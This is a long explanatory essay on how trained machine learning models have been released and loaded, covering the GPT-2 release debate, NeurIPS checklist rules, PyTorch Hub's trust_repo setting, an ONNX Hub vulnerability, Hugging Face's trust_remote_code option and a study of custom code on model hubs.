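On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI released a paper and a much smaller version, but held back the full model, its training code and its dataset because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam, or abusive posts in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

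In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019), a founder of fast.ai, called the decision "unusual" because the field was normally very open about sharing trained models. When trained models appeared on the NeurIPS checklist 14 months later, the conference was writing down an expectation that many researchers already held.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang mainly argued that people are harder to fool once they know what a technology can do. Photoshop made it easy to fake photographs, for example, but everyone has heard of it. Zhang also argued that researchers progress quickly because they can build on each other's work, and that they need to check extraordinary claims. Zhang suggested that if OpenAI was worried, it could announce a release date in the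 near future and give the public time to prepare.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in a reply published in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman was most concerned about astroturfing (faking public support for a cause). Earlier campaigns had been detected because their comments were nearly identical, but GPT-2 could write a different one each time. Zelikman also doubted the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that distrusting all text would do far more harm than distrusting photographs because people rely on written language for almost everything they tell each other. Zelikman suggested that legitimate researchers could get the model under contract.

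Both writers expected others to replicate the model before long, so much depended on how hard that would be. Howard made an estimate. OpenAI's previous model had needed 8 GPUs for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so it might need 80. A rented server with 8 GPUs cost $7.34 an hour, and ten of them for a 30-day month would cost

10 × $7.34 × 24 × 30 ≈ $53,000.

Howard doubled this figure to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, while a small organization trying to detect one might not be able to. But the delay would give everyone a couple of months to prepare, and Howard did not take a side.

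The estimate was about right. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling had trained their own version of GPT-2, using computing time that would have cost about $50,000. They published the weights. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests, but they could not tell whether they had filtered the training data in the same way, because OpenAI had published few details and did not answer their questions. *Addendum*, another replicator's account of their own attempt, describes a model that matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. Without the original checkpoint, outsiders could build something similar to GPT-2 but could not directly check OpenAI's scores.

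OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in May and August, and shared the biggest ones privately with selected partners. For a time others followed its example. OpenAI's six-month review lists Hugging Face, which decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the team behind GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers saw OpenAI's approach as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

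In November 2019, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

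Zhang could cite this outcome as evidence that the model had never been very dangerous, and Zelikman could cite it as evidence that the delay had given people time to study the model. But the replication shows that withholding the weights delayed even students by only about six months. Later developers had trouble achieving even that delay. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the company had opened a hosted version.

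Howard compared a sudden release to a zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone can prepare. But Howard, Zhang and Zelikman all wrote about what people might do with text the model generated, and none of them discussed whether the model file could harm the person who downloaded it.

### What NeurIPS asks of authors now

Releasing weights is still optional at NeurIPS. *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a paper on testing medical AI systems, includes the conference's checklist as it stood in May 2025. Researchers who introduced a new model had to give readers a way to access or rebuild it. The guidelines listed "releasing of a model checkpoint" as one option and access to a model on a company's own servers as another. Many researchers choose to release a checkpoint. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), for instance, answers a question about open data and code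 by promising to release the final checkpoints if the conference accepts the paper.

The checklist in the NeurIPS (2026) formatting instructions keeps the same wording on checkpoints. It has 16 questions, and the conference rejects any paper that leaves it out. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and reviewers cannot reject a paper only for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution.

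Despite this expectation, Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied (CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The share with trained weights also fell, though less sharply. The proportion of papers on experimental topics rose over the same period, so a shift toward theory doesn't explain the decline.

None of the 16 questions in the 2026 checklist is about whether a released file is safe to load. The closest, on safeguards, covers models with "a high risk for misuse" and suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. The question on broader impacts mentions security as one possible kind of harm to society. Authors who use someone else's model should cite the original paper, state the version and name the license, which helps establish where the model came from. Those who release a new model should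 document its training, license and limitations. They can complete the whole form without stating the format of the weights, giving a checksum, or mentioning that the model needs code from its repository.

NeurIPS hides authors' names during review and tells authors to anonymize any code and data they release at that stage, so a reviewer who loads a submitted checkpoint, unlike a later reader, can't take the author's reputation into account. To spare reviewers from installing software, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors supply their evaluation code as a notebook that reviewers can run on a hosted service such as Google Colab. This would also keep a stranger's code off the reviewer's own computer.

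## What did PyTorch Hub change in 2019?

In early 2019, a researcher who read about a PyTorch model could often download both its weights and its code. Making the two work together still took some effort. The researcher had to copy the code from GitHub, install the other software it needed, build the model, and load the right checkpoint into it. PyTorch's developers combined these steps in a function called `torch.hub.load`. With it, one line produces a working image classifier:

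`model = torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'resnet18', pretrained=True)`

The first argument gives the owner and name of a GitHub repository, the second names a model in it, and the third specifies that the model should have trained weights. PyTorch downloads the repository's Python code and runs it, and that code then downloads the weights.

### What happens when the line runs

An author who wants to publish a model this way adds a file called `hubconf.py` to the repository. The file lists the packages that the models need and contains one Python function, called an entrypoint, for each model. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* for version 1.12 has the whole procedure for loading one:

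1. PyTorch splits the repository's name into owner and title. Users can add a branch or a tag (a label for one version) after a colon. If they don't, PyTorch takes the `main` branch, or `master` if there is no `main`.
2. PyTorch looks on the user's computer for a copy of the repository from an earlier call. If it finds one, it skips the next step.
3. It checks with GitHub that the branch or tag belongs to this repository, downloads the repository as a zip file, and unpacks it.
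4. It imports `hubconf.py`, which runs the code in that file.
5. It stops with an error if the user lacks any of the listed packages.
6. It calls the entrypoint, passing along options such as `pretrained=True`, and gives the user whatever the entrypoint returns.

The check in step 3 is needed because anyone can copy a GitHub repository to their own account, and GitHub also makes the commits (saved changes) in that copy available under the original's address. Without the check, a line that named `pytorch/vision` and a commit could have fetched a stranger's code.

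The entrypoint handles the weights, so this procedure has no separate step for them. In its version 2.2 documentation, PyTorch recommends that authors attach files under 2 GB to a GitHub release, but an entrypoint can download from any address. The documentation's sample code uses `load_state_dict_from_url`, the later version of PyTorch's early download function, and leaves its checksum check off.

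A dishonest author can therefore run code on a user's computer when PyTorch imports `hubconf.py`, when it calls the entrypoint, and when it opens the weights, if they are pickled. Even if the author is honest, an intruder who replaces a pickled weights file on the author's rented server could run code on the computer of everyone who downloads the file.

`torch.hub.list` shows which models a repository offers, and `torch.hub.help` prints the description of one. Both import the repository's `hubconf.py`, so even listing the models runs the author's code. Reading the file on GitHub's website gives the same information without the risk of running it.

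### The June 2019 announcement

PyTorch (2019) announced the Hub on June 10 of that year in a blog post, *Towards Reproducible Research with PyTorch Hub*. The function was already a few months old. Packt Hub had described it in a report on PyTorch 1.0, which came out in December 2018.

The PyTorch team argued that the Hub was needed because many machine learning papers are hard or impossible to reproduce. The team said that releasing code and trained models, as researchers often did, was helpful but "still leaves a number of steps for users to figure out for themselves". The Hub took care of those steps, which made it much easier to check a model's reported score, but not how the researchers had trained it.

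According to Synced's *New Facebook PyTorch Hub Facilitates Reproducibility Testing*, the Hub opened as a beta with 18 models, including Hugging Face's version of BERT. To add a model, an author put a `hubconf.py` file in the model's own repository and sent the PyTorch team a pull request. The team wanted "high-quality, easily-reproducible, maximally-beneficial models", and reserved the right to ask for changes or reject low-quality ones. It would not accept models trained on private data, because the Hub was for open research. It welcomed rival versions of models already listed and planned to let users vote for the best.

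Contributors had to host the weights themselves, in their "favorite cloud storage" or on GitHub. Those who could not afford this could ask the team for help. This had changed little since the Caffe Model Zoo, where authors also chose where to keep their files.

Normally, an author who fixes a bug in a Python package has to release a new version, and users have to install it. With PyTorch Hub, the author could just change the repository, and users could download it again by adding `force_reload=True` to the line that loads the model. The PyTorch team wrote that this would spare authors "the burden of repetitive package releases" and give users "the freshest available models".

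This convenience can make results harder to reproduce. A package release has a version number, so a paper can name it and a reader can install the same one years later. A line that names only `pytorch/vision` downloads whatever code is on the main branch that day. Two people who run it a year apart may get different code without any warning. Someone who never refreshes their downloaded copy will keep using the first version they got.

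The team acknowledged that users need stability, and gave the example of a Facebook repository that served its models from a separate branch called `hub`. But owners can change a branch at any time. Tags are more stable, though owners can move those too. A commit ID, which Git computes from the contents, is the most exact choice, but by default PyTorch accepts one only if the commit is the latest on a branch or has a tag.

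In version 1.12, the reload option deletes only the repository's folder, although according to PyTorch's documentation it also deletes the downloaded weights. Weights that `load_state_dict_from_url` saved earlier stay in a separate folder, and the function uses them again if the file name is the same. A user who asks for the newest model could therefore get new code with old weights.

The team did not mention security in the post, even in its answers to expected questions, and did not warn users to load models only from repository owners they trusted. This is easier to understand because the post's examples came from torchvision, Hugging Face and Facebook, and anyone who had installed PyTorch was already running code from torchvision's maintainers. Researchers also routinely ran strangers' code from GitHub, and installing a stranger's Python package can run their code too.

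PyTorch Hub made running authors' code the normal way to get a model, though it gave authors no new power over users' computers. In Caffe's zoo, most users needed an author's code only for unusual models, but PyTorch Hub users ran it for every model, even a standard one like ResNet-18. They also no longer had to copy or install the code first, which is when they might have looked at it.

### The reviewed list and the unrestricted command

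The PyTorch team reviewed models for a page on its website, but `torch.hub.load` does not check whether a model is listed there. The function accepts any public GitHub repository with a `hubconf.py` file, including repositories the team has never reviewed.

The review was also of limited use for models on the list, because authors could change their code and weights after the team accepted a model. The team looked at a pull request, while the code stayed in the author's repository and the weights stayed wherever the author had put them. The announcement did not mention the team recording the commit it had approved or a checksum of the weights. Authors could publish changes without asking anyone, which was one of the Hub's selling points.

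The list still helped users choose between image classifiers, because a model's inclusion meant that someone at PyTorch had considered it good enough to recommend. That is some evidence of the model's quality, and weak evidence that its author was honest at the time.

### From a warning to a question

In early 2022, developers addressed the problem that someone had raised in issue 71205 on PyTorch's GitHub page. PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement*, the note attached to the resulting code change, summarizes the complaint: `torch.hub.load` "assumes that the user trusts the repo" that the code comes from. The change added a setting called `trust_repo` to the functions for loading a model, listing models and reading their descriptions. It appeared in version 1.12, in June 2022, with four possible values:

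- `True` adds the repository to a list of trusted ones on the user's computer and loads the model without asking.
- `False` always asks the user for permission.
- `"check"` asks only if PyTorch does not already consider the repository trusted.
- `None` prints a warning about an untrusted repository, then downloads and runs its code anyway.

The default was `None`. The developers wrote in the documentation that they would remove this option and make `"check"` the default in version 1.14. When they numbered the release after 1.13 as 2.0 instead, they moved the planned change to that version. Version 2.0 came out on March 15, 2023, without the change. The documentation for PyTorch 2.2, released on January 30, 2024, still listed `None` as the default, to be replaced in version 2.0.

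The switch finally came in version 2.11, which PyTorch (2026) released on March 23.

| PyTorch version | Release date | Default for an unfamiliar repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2018 | runs the code |
| 1.12 | June 28, 2022 | warns, then runs the code |
| 2.0 | March 15, 2023 | warns, then runs the code |
| 2.2 | January 30, 2024 | warns, then runs the code |
| 2.11 | March 23, 2026 | asks first |
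| 2.14 | September 2, 2026 | asks first |

The developers missed their target of version 2.0 by three years and eight days. By then, it had been almost three years and nine months since they introduced the setting, and more than six years and nine months since the Hub was announced.

In the release notes for 2.11, PyTorch's developers did not explain the delay, but they listed the switch among the changes that can break existing code. That suggests they likely delayed it because a program running overnight on a server has nobody to answer a prompt, so it would stop there or fail. A warning lets the program continue, but the download begins right away, so the warning protects only users who read it and stop the program at once.

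Users had few opportunities to read the warning. To avoid annoying people when introducing the setting, the developers made PyTorch 1.12 trust any repository it had downloaded before. Under the default, the first call printed the warning and saved the repository's folder. The second call found that folder and printed nothing, so ignoring the warning once had the same effect as agreeing to trust the repository. The same rule applied to the stricter `"check"` setting, so a user who switched to it after ignoring the warning would not have been asked whether to trust that repository.

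Version 1.12 also skipped the warning for every repository from four GitHub accounts: `facebookresearch`, `facebookincubator`, `pytorch` and `fairinternal`. This list was not based on which models had been reviewed for the website. Loading a model from Hugging Face's repositories for the first time would trigger the warning, even though its BERT had been on the Hub since launch. A new Facebook research project would load without the warning even if the Hub team had never looked at it.

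When PyTorch does ask, the user's answer applies to a repository's owner and name, so after a "yes" PyTorch will fetch later versions of the code without asking again. If an attacker later takes over the owner's account, a user who reloads the model to get the latest fixes will run the attacker's code.

In version 1.12, users saw a warning that they were about to "download and run code from an untrusted repository". The prompt asked whether they trusted the repository and wished to add it to their list, but didn't mention running code. Pressing Enter without typing anything counted as a refusal, which is the safer choice.

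Many people copy the loading command from a model's web page. If the page's author has included `trust_repo=True` in that command, users who run it give their consent without being asked whether they trust the repository. The author may only have wanted an example that works on a server.

The new default has another gap, because its question covers only the repository and the weights can come from somewhere else. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's normal loading function has used the restricted pickle reader by default. But in the documentation for 2.14, which PyTorch (2026) released on September 2, `load_state_dict_from_url` still defaults to the unrestricted reader, and PyTorch recommends the restricted one as an option for untrusted sources. This makes little difference if the repository's owner is malicious, because `hubconf.py` has already run by the time the weights are loaded, but it matters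 if the owner is honest and someone else has tampered with the weights.

### ONNX Hub and the setting called "silent"

ONNX is an open format for moving models between frameworks, and its developers offered a similar download function, `onnx.hub.load`. It could fetch models from ONNX's own model zoo or other repositories. The function downloaded and read a model file, a protocol buffer like Caffe's, instead of importing a Python file from the repository.

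This function's default checks were stricter than PyTorch's. According to ONNX's published source code, it trusted only the main branch of the official model repository. Before downloading a model from anywhere else, it displayed a warning that the repository "is not trusted and may contain security vulnerabilities" and required the user to enter "y" to continue.

The function also had a `silent` setting, which the documentation described as a way to suppress the warning message. But the warning and the question were in the same block of code, so `silent=True` turned off both. A programmer who wanted fewer messages would also have lost the chance to refuse. PyTorch kept these choices separate, and its `verbose` setting hides some messages without affecting trust.

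GitHub's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* (2026) reported this as a security flaw on March 16, a week before PyTorch 2.11 came out. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-28500 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and affects ONNX up to version 1.20.1. The developers fixed it in the 1.21.0 series by removing the feature. Fehlner's *ONNX v1.21.0 Released* (2026), which announced the final version, mentioned other security improvements but not this removal.

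GitHub rated the ONNX flaw high in severity, though the rating counts only the theft of confidential data and no damage to the victim's files. An attacker needed a program that used `silent=True` and loaded a model from a repository the attacker controlled. Even then, a model file would not normally run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-28500 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an attacker stealing passwords and keys by combining the flaw with a second one in the way ONNX handles files. An attacker using `torch.hub.load` needed no second flaw, because the function was designed to run the repository's code. Loading without asking the user was PyTorch's documented default for years. In ONNX, the same behavior received a vulnerability number because the function was supposed to ask.

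### Why the ONNX checksums could not help

ONNX Hub checked the SHA256 of every model that had one listed, and compared all 64 digits. This looks much stronger than PyTorch's optional check of eight. But the expected values came from a file called `ONNX_HUB_MANIFEST.json`, which was in the same repository as the models. A dishonest publisher could therefore list a correct checksum for a malicious model, just as an attacker could in the Caffe zoo. (The publisher could also leave the value out, in which case the function skipped the check.)

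The usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence makes the problem clear. Suppose a user thinks that one repository in 1,000 is malicious, which is odds of 1 to 999. After seeing the checksums match, the user should multiply these odds by the probability of a match if the publisher is malicious, divided by the probability of a match if the publisher is honest. Leaving aside damaged downloads, both probabilities are 1, so the odds are

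(1/999) × (1/1) = 1/999,

exactly as before. More digits would not change this, because the publisher never has to search for a file that fits someone else's value.

The checksums did not reveal when a publisher replaced a good model with a bad one. The function saved each model under a name that began with its checksum, but it fetched the current manifest on every call and looked only for a file with the current checksum in its name. If an attacker changed the model and the manifest together, the function would not find such a file, so it would download the new model and confirm that it matched the new checksum. It would never compare the new model with the old copy, which would still be in the user's folder with the old checksum in its name.

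A user could detect the replacement by comparing the file's checksum with one they had saved earlier, or with one in separately installed software like torchvision. Neither would help if the publisher's first upload was malicious. To guard against that, someone other than the publisher would have to examine the model and publish its checksum where the publisher could not edit it.

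## How did Hugging Face make downloading models routine?

Hugging Face's Transformers library began as a PyTorch version of a single model, BERT, which Google had released with code for its own framework, TensorFlow. The oldest lines in the README of Hugging Face's *PyTorch Pretrained BERT* (2018) date from November 2 of that year.

An early copy of that README survives in PyPI's *PyTorch Pretrained Bert*, a page on Python's public software index. The package offered five BERT models by name, and one line loaded the smallest English one:

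`model = BertModel.from_pretrained('bert-base-uncased')`

The README's example hides the second "Henson" in "Who was Jim Henson ? Jim Henson was a puppeteer", and BERT predicts the missing word. Users could also fine-tune the model to recognize paraphrases, which took under ten minutes on one GPU.

Someone had to convert Google's weights, as with the copies of VGG-16, and Hugging Face made its conversion unusually easy to check. The package included the conversion script, so users who distrusted the converted weights could convert Google's checkpoint themselves. It also included notebooks that ran both versions of the model on the same text and compared their internal values. The differences had a standard deviation of less than one millionth, about what rounding would produce.

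Hugging Face soon added other models built from transformers, the type of network that BERT uses. By February 2019 it was calling the library a "Big & Extending Repository" in the README's title. It next renamed the library PyTorch-Transformers, which had 7 architectures and 30 sets of weights, according to PyPI's *Repository of pre-trained NLP Transformer models*. The company had chosen all of these models itself, so the library was still a model zoo.

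Hugging Face then let users upload their own models. *HuggingFace's Transformers* (2019) describes a Model Hub "open to the community", with 2,097 models from users. The text mentions COVID-19, so that count comes from a later revision. One of the models was SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, which a community contributor submitted with a model card.

Users loaded other people's uploads to the hub by name, with the same function they used for Hugging Face's own conversions. The 2018 package could already load a stranger's model, but users had to enter its web address instead of a name.

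### From a name to a version

Today's `from_pretrained` has to find the right files before it can load anything. Given a name such as `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`, it does roughly this:

1. It looks for a folder with that name on the user's computer. If there is one, it loads the model from there.
2. Otherwise it treats the name as a repository on Hugging Face's site. The part before the slash is the account that owns the repository.
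3. It chooses a revision, which is a version of the repository. By default this is the latest commit on the `main` branch.
4. It downloads the configuration, `config.json`, which identifies the architecture.
5. It looks for the weights. If the repository has a safetensors file, the library takes that, and otherwise it looks for a pickle, usually called `pytorch_model.bin`.
6. It saves the files in a cache, a folder on the user's computer organized by repository and commit, and builds the model from them.

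PyTorch Hub keeps using the first copy of a repository it downloads until the user asks for a new one, whereas Hugging Face's library normally contacts the site on every call and downloads any files the author has changed on `main`. Users get corrections without doing anything, but the same line of code can load different weights on different days. An attacker who takes over an account can also get altered files to existing users the next time they run their programs.

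To prevent this, a user can pin a revision by adding `revision=` and a commit ID, a string of 40 hexadecimal digits. The setting also accepts branches and tags, but owners can move those, as on PyTorch Hub. Pinning also keeps out the author's bug fixes, and it doesn't protect against a model that was already malicious when the user pinned it.

### What a short name leaves out

A researcher who downloaded VGG-16 in 2014 could see that the file came from Oxford's server. In 2018, a researcher could type just the name `bert-base-uncased`, because Hugging Face's library had the download address in its code. HetSeq, a project that copied this code, still has the list of model names and addresses. It pairs `bert-base-uncased` with an archive called `bert-base-uncased.tar.gz` in Hugging Face's storage on Amazon S3.

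Google had trained this model, Hugging Face had converted it, and Amazon stored it, but the name didn't include any of these companies or the file format. According to the README, such an archive holds a configuration file and a `pytorch_model.bin` saved with PyTorch's usual function, so the second file is a pickle. Hugging Face's *Loading Google AI or OpenAI pre-trained weights or PyTorch dump* shows that OpenAI's GPT-2 came the same way, under the name `gpt2`.

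When Lasagne's owners changed their storage settings, they broke every script that contained the old links. Hugging Face hid the addresses of its files, so it could move them and update the library or redirect the name without breaking users' scripts.

Model names on the hub now usually include an account, which gives users some indication of who published a model, but they don't show the file format. Of two models with similar names, one may be stored as safetensors and the other as a pickle, and an author can add or remove either file later. Hugging Face gives some organizations a verified badge, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that the badge confirms the organization's identity and doesn't mean that anyone has audited its models.

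### Three million repositories and a buyer

Researchers who copied the hub's model repositories in August 2022 collected 63,182 of them. Siddiq and colleagues put the total at about 2.1 million in January 2026. On November 26, 2026, a security researcher counted 3,273,389 public ones while scanning them for malware, as reported in Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. From the first count to the last, the hub grew by a factor of

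3,273,389 / 63,182 ≈ 51.8 ≈ 2^5.7.

It therefore doubled 5.7 times in 51 months, or about once every nine months. (The three groups may not have counted in quite the same way, and many repositories contain fine-tuned or compressed copies of the same few models.)

Percentage growth has slowed since January 2026, but the hub still gained more than a million repositories in under eleven months, or about 3,500 a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take more than 70 people working eight hours a day. PyTorch's list opened with 18 models, few enough for its team to look at every one.

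The hub's size also made the company valuable. Fortune (2026) describes Hugging Face as a ten-year-old New York startup named after an emoji. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Nvidia's chief executive announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). He wrote that more than 18 million people use the site, and promised that it would remain open to models from every developer. He also promised that users could choose their own chips and cloud services and would not need Nvidia's hardware.

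According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia put three of these promises in its filing with the US financial regulator: to keep the platform open, to let people upload and download what they choose, and to support other chip makers. The promise that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware comes only from Huang and is not in the filing. None of the commitments covers how the site checks uploads, though Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety.

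The sale has not closed. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report recounted in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Huang left Nvidia in November and returned on December 1. On December 4, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

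The site's owner matters to people who load models by name because the owner controls which files a name leads to. Most programs that call `from_pretrained` contain no other address for those files.

### Permission to run the author's code

A name and a configuration are enough to load a model only if Transformers already has code for the model's architecture. Otherwise the model's author has to put Python files in the repository. Siddiq and colleagues mention that this code can include new designs for attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to each other), preprocessing for particular fields, and optimizations for particular hardware.

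In these repositories, the configuration specifies the Python files and the class to use. Transformers runs this code only with the user's permission. Later releases of version 4 show a prompt with a notice that the repository contains custom code, and the user can choose whether to run it. If the user refuses or doesn't answer within 15 seconds, loading fails with an error. Users can also agree in advance by writing `trust_remote_code=True`, and the prompt includes a recommendation to do this to avoid the question in future.

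The `trust_remote_code=True` setting does not record which code the user agreed to. A program that uses it without pinning a revision will run whatever Python files are in the repository on the day it runs. Pinning a commit mostly solves this, but a configuration can also refer to Python files in another account's repository, which the user has to pin separately with the `code_revision` setting.

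Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could exploit this. The attacker could copy a good model, add harmful code, and publish the result as an improved version. Or they could steal a well-known author's password or access token and change the original model, which users would be more likely to trust because of its reputation and download count. They could also tamper with the files on the way to the user or in the user's cache, and the repository would still look clean.

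Some models need code from their repository only until the Transformers developers add the architecture to the library. Users can then run the library's version. Before that, they can run the author's code, rewrite it themselves, or wait.

### How common is custom code?

Siddiq and colleagues started from a list of 15 model hubs and kept the five that were public, allowed them to list every repository, and had models that load through a standard function that can run custom code. The five were Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, the Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG, and OpenMMLab, a collection of computer vision projects. They counted a repository as having custom code if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained Python files with certain names, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`.

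| Platform | Share with custom code | Number of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 of 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 of 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 of 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 of 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 of 2,107,935 |

The figure is 100% for PyTorch Hub because it cannot load anything without a `hubconf.py`. It is also 100% for OpenMMLab because the project has its own loading library, so the researchers included all of its repositories.

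Hugging Face's 1.74% may be too high, because some repositories may contain a file with a matching name that isn't needed to load the model. It could also be too low, since the paper gives the hub's size as 1.7 million in one place, which would make the share about 2.2%. More importantly, it is a share of repositories, not downloads, so DeepSeek-R1 counts the same as a student's experiment that nobody else has opened. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people run custom code. The share could be much higher among new language models, since 64.4% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face are for generating text.

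The number of repositories with custom code created on Hugging Face each month rose from fewer than a hundred in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute that peak to two famous releases, Meta's Llama 4 on April 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on April 29. Qwen3 can explain little of it, because only a day or so of April remained. Their explanation better fits the jump to 3,405 in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1.

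OpenCSG's figures mostly reflect copying. Its users created 4 custom-code repositories in July 2024, 3,863 in August and 3 in September. The researchers attribute the August spike to a feature that copies repositories from other sites in bulk. August accounts for more than 60% of OpenCSG's total, so the study's roughly 46,000 repositories probably include many duplicates.

### What the security warnings mean

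The researchers then looked for security problems in the code. The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers traced which functions call which others and found that 67,009 of the files could run while a model loads. They checked these files with three static analyzers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They also used YARA, which searches files for patterns associated with malware.

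The table gives the percentage of custom-code repositories in which each tool found at least one match.

| Platform | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| OpenCSG | 31.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ModelScope | 6.7 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| OpenMMLab | 75.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 75.0 |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.2 | 38.5 | 0 | 11.5 |

Which platform is worst depends on the tool. Among the three large hubs, OpenCSG has the highest rate by Bandit's count and the lowest by Semgrep's, and the reverse is true of ModelScope. For the two small platforms, a few repositories make a large difference. On PyTorch Hub, a single repository changes the rate by almost four percentage points.

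Most of these static analyzer warnings are only weak reasons to read the code. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were uses of `assert`, a Python statement that stops the program if a condition is false, which programmers use to catch their own mistakes. Semgrep's most frequent finding was the use of NumPy, a library for arrays, inside a PyTorch model, which mainly affects speed and compatibility.

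Other findings are probably false alarms caused by the word "token". Bandit reported about 10,000 passwords written directly into the code on Hugging Face. It looks for text assigned to variables whose names contain words such as "password", "secret" or "token". In most software a token is a kind of password, but in a language model it is a piece of text, and nearly every such model has a variable for the token that marks the start or end of a passage. The same confusion may explain why more than 98% of CodeQL's findings on Hugging Face were for comparing secrets in a way that could leak them through timing.

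Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work in which 91% of Bandit's warnings were correct. That is some reason to take the tool seriously, but a warning can correctly identify an `assert` even when there is nothing for an attacker to exploit. The researchers also call their results a lower bound, since Python programs can load code in ways that static analysis misses. That is a reasonable claim about how much code can run, but there could still be fewer vulnerabilities than warnings.

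Semgrep flagged 1,557 uses of pickle-based functions in PyTorch code on Hugging Face and 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as Python. A user who loads weights from a safetensors file could still be exposed to a malicious pickle if the repository's code opens one. Bandit also flagged 3,803 downloads from the Hugging Face hub as unsafe because the code didn't pin a revision. Even if a user pinned the first repository, its code might still fetch files from a second one that could change.

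YARA's results contain little evidence of malware. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for a file format used in 3D design, which would be odd to find in Python code, so they are most likely coincidences of bytes. Others were for text associated with detecting virtual machines. Malware sometimes checks for virtual machines to hide from researchers, but ordinary software also checks for them. In their results, Siddiq and colleagues treat these matches as indicators and not as clear evidence of malware, but in their conclusion they are less careful and call them malicious code.

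### What the platforms do about it

Siddiq and colleagues also compared the protections that each platform had in October 2025.

| Platform | Review by people | Automated malware scanning | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | no | on every upload | labels on scanned files, notices about custom code |
| ModelScope | no | none documented | notice about custom code after download |
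| OpenCSG | optional moderation | none documented | none documented |
| OpenMMLab | maintainers approve changes | none documented | none documented |
| PyTorch Hub | no | none documented | warning or question, depending on `trust_repo` |

"None documented" means that the researchers found no public description of a safeguard, though the platform could still have one. The entry for PyTorch Hub covers the loading function, not the reviewed list on PyTorch's website. At the time of the comparison, the function still gave a warning by default.

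Of the five platforms, Hugging Face clearly does the most to protect users. It scans uploads for known malware, dangerous pickle files, and accidentally published passwords, and also uses scanners from outside security companies. But it scans files after they are uploaded, so someone could download a malicious file before Hugging Face has labeled it. None of the five platforms isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer while it runs.

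The scanners also suit checkpoints better than Python files. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of them, including the antivirus program ClamAV and the pickle scanner PickleScan, on the repositories in their study. The scanners flagged none of the code that runs during loading. That code may contain no malware, but most of these tools look for harmful instructions inside saved objects, so they would have missed much of what an attacker could write in an ordinary Python file.

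OpenMMLab's maintainers instead read each proposed change before accepting it, which is possible with 16 repositories. Bandit still gave warnings for 12 of them. These warnings may reflect Bandit's rules more than careless review, since Bandit flags uses of `assert`, which the maintainers had no reason to reject.

### What developers thought the setting did

Finally, the researchers searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and two forums for discussions of `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`. They kept 612 discussions that dealt with the settings in substance and sorted them by topic. Two of the researchers selected the discussions separately and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.50), so a senior colleague settled the differences.

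Many of the discussions were about getting a model to work. Some developers couldn't tell where to put the setting, and others switched it on but another layer of software didn't pass it along. Some hosting services didn't allow custom code. An update to Transformers could break a model whose Python files were written for an older version. People with these problems mostly wanted to get rid of the error, and some asked the Transformers maintainers to add the architecture to the library so that they wouldn't need the setting.

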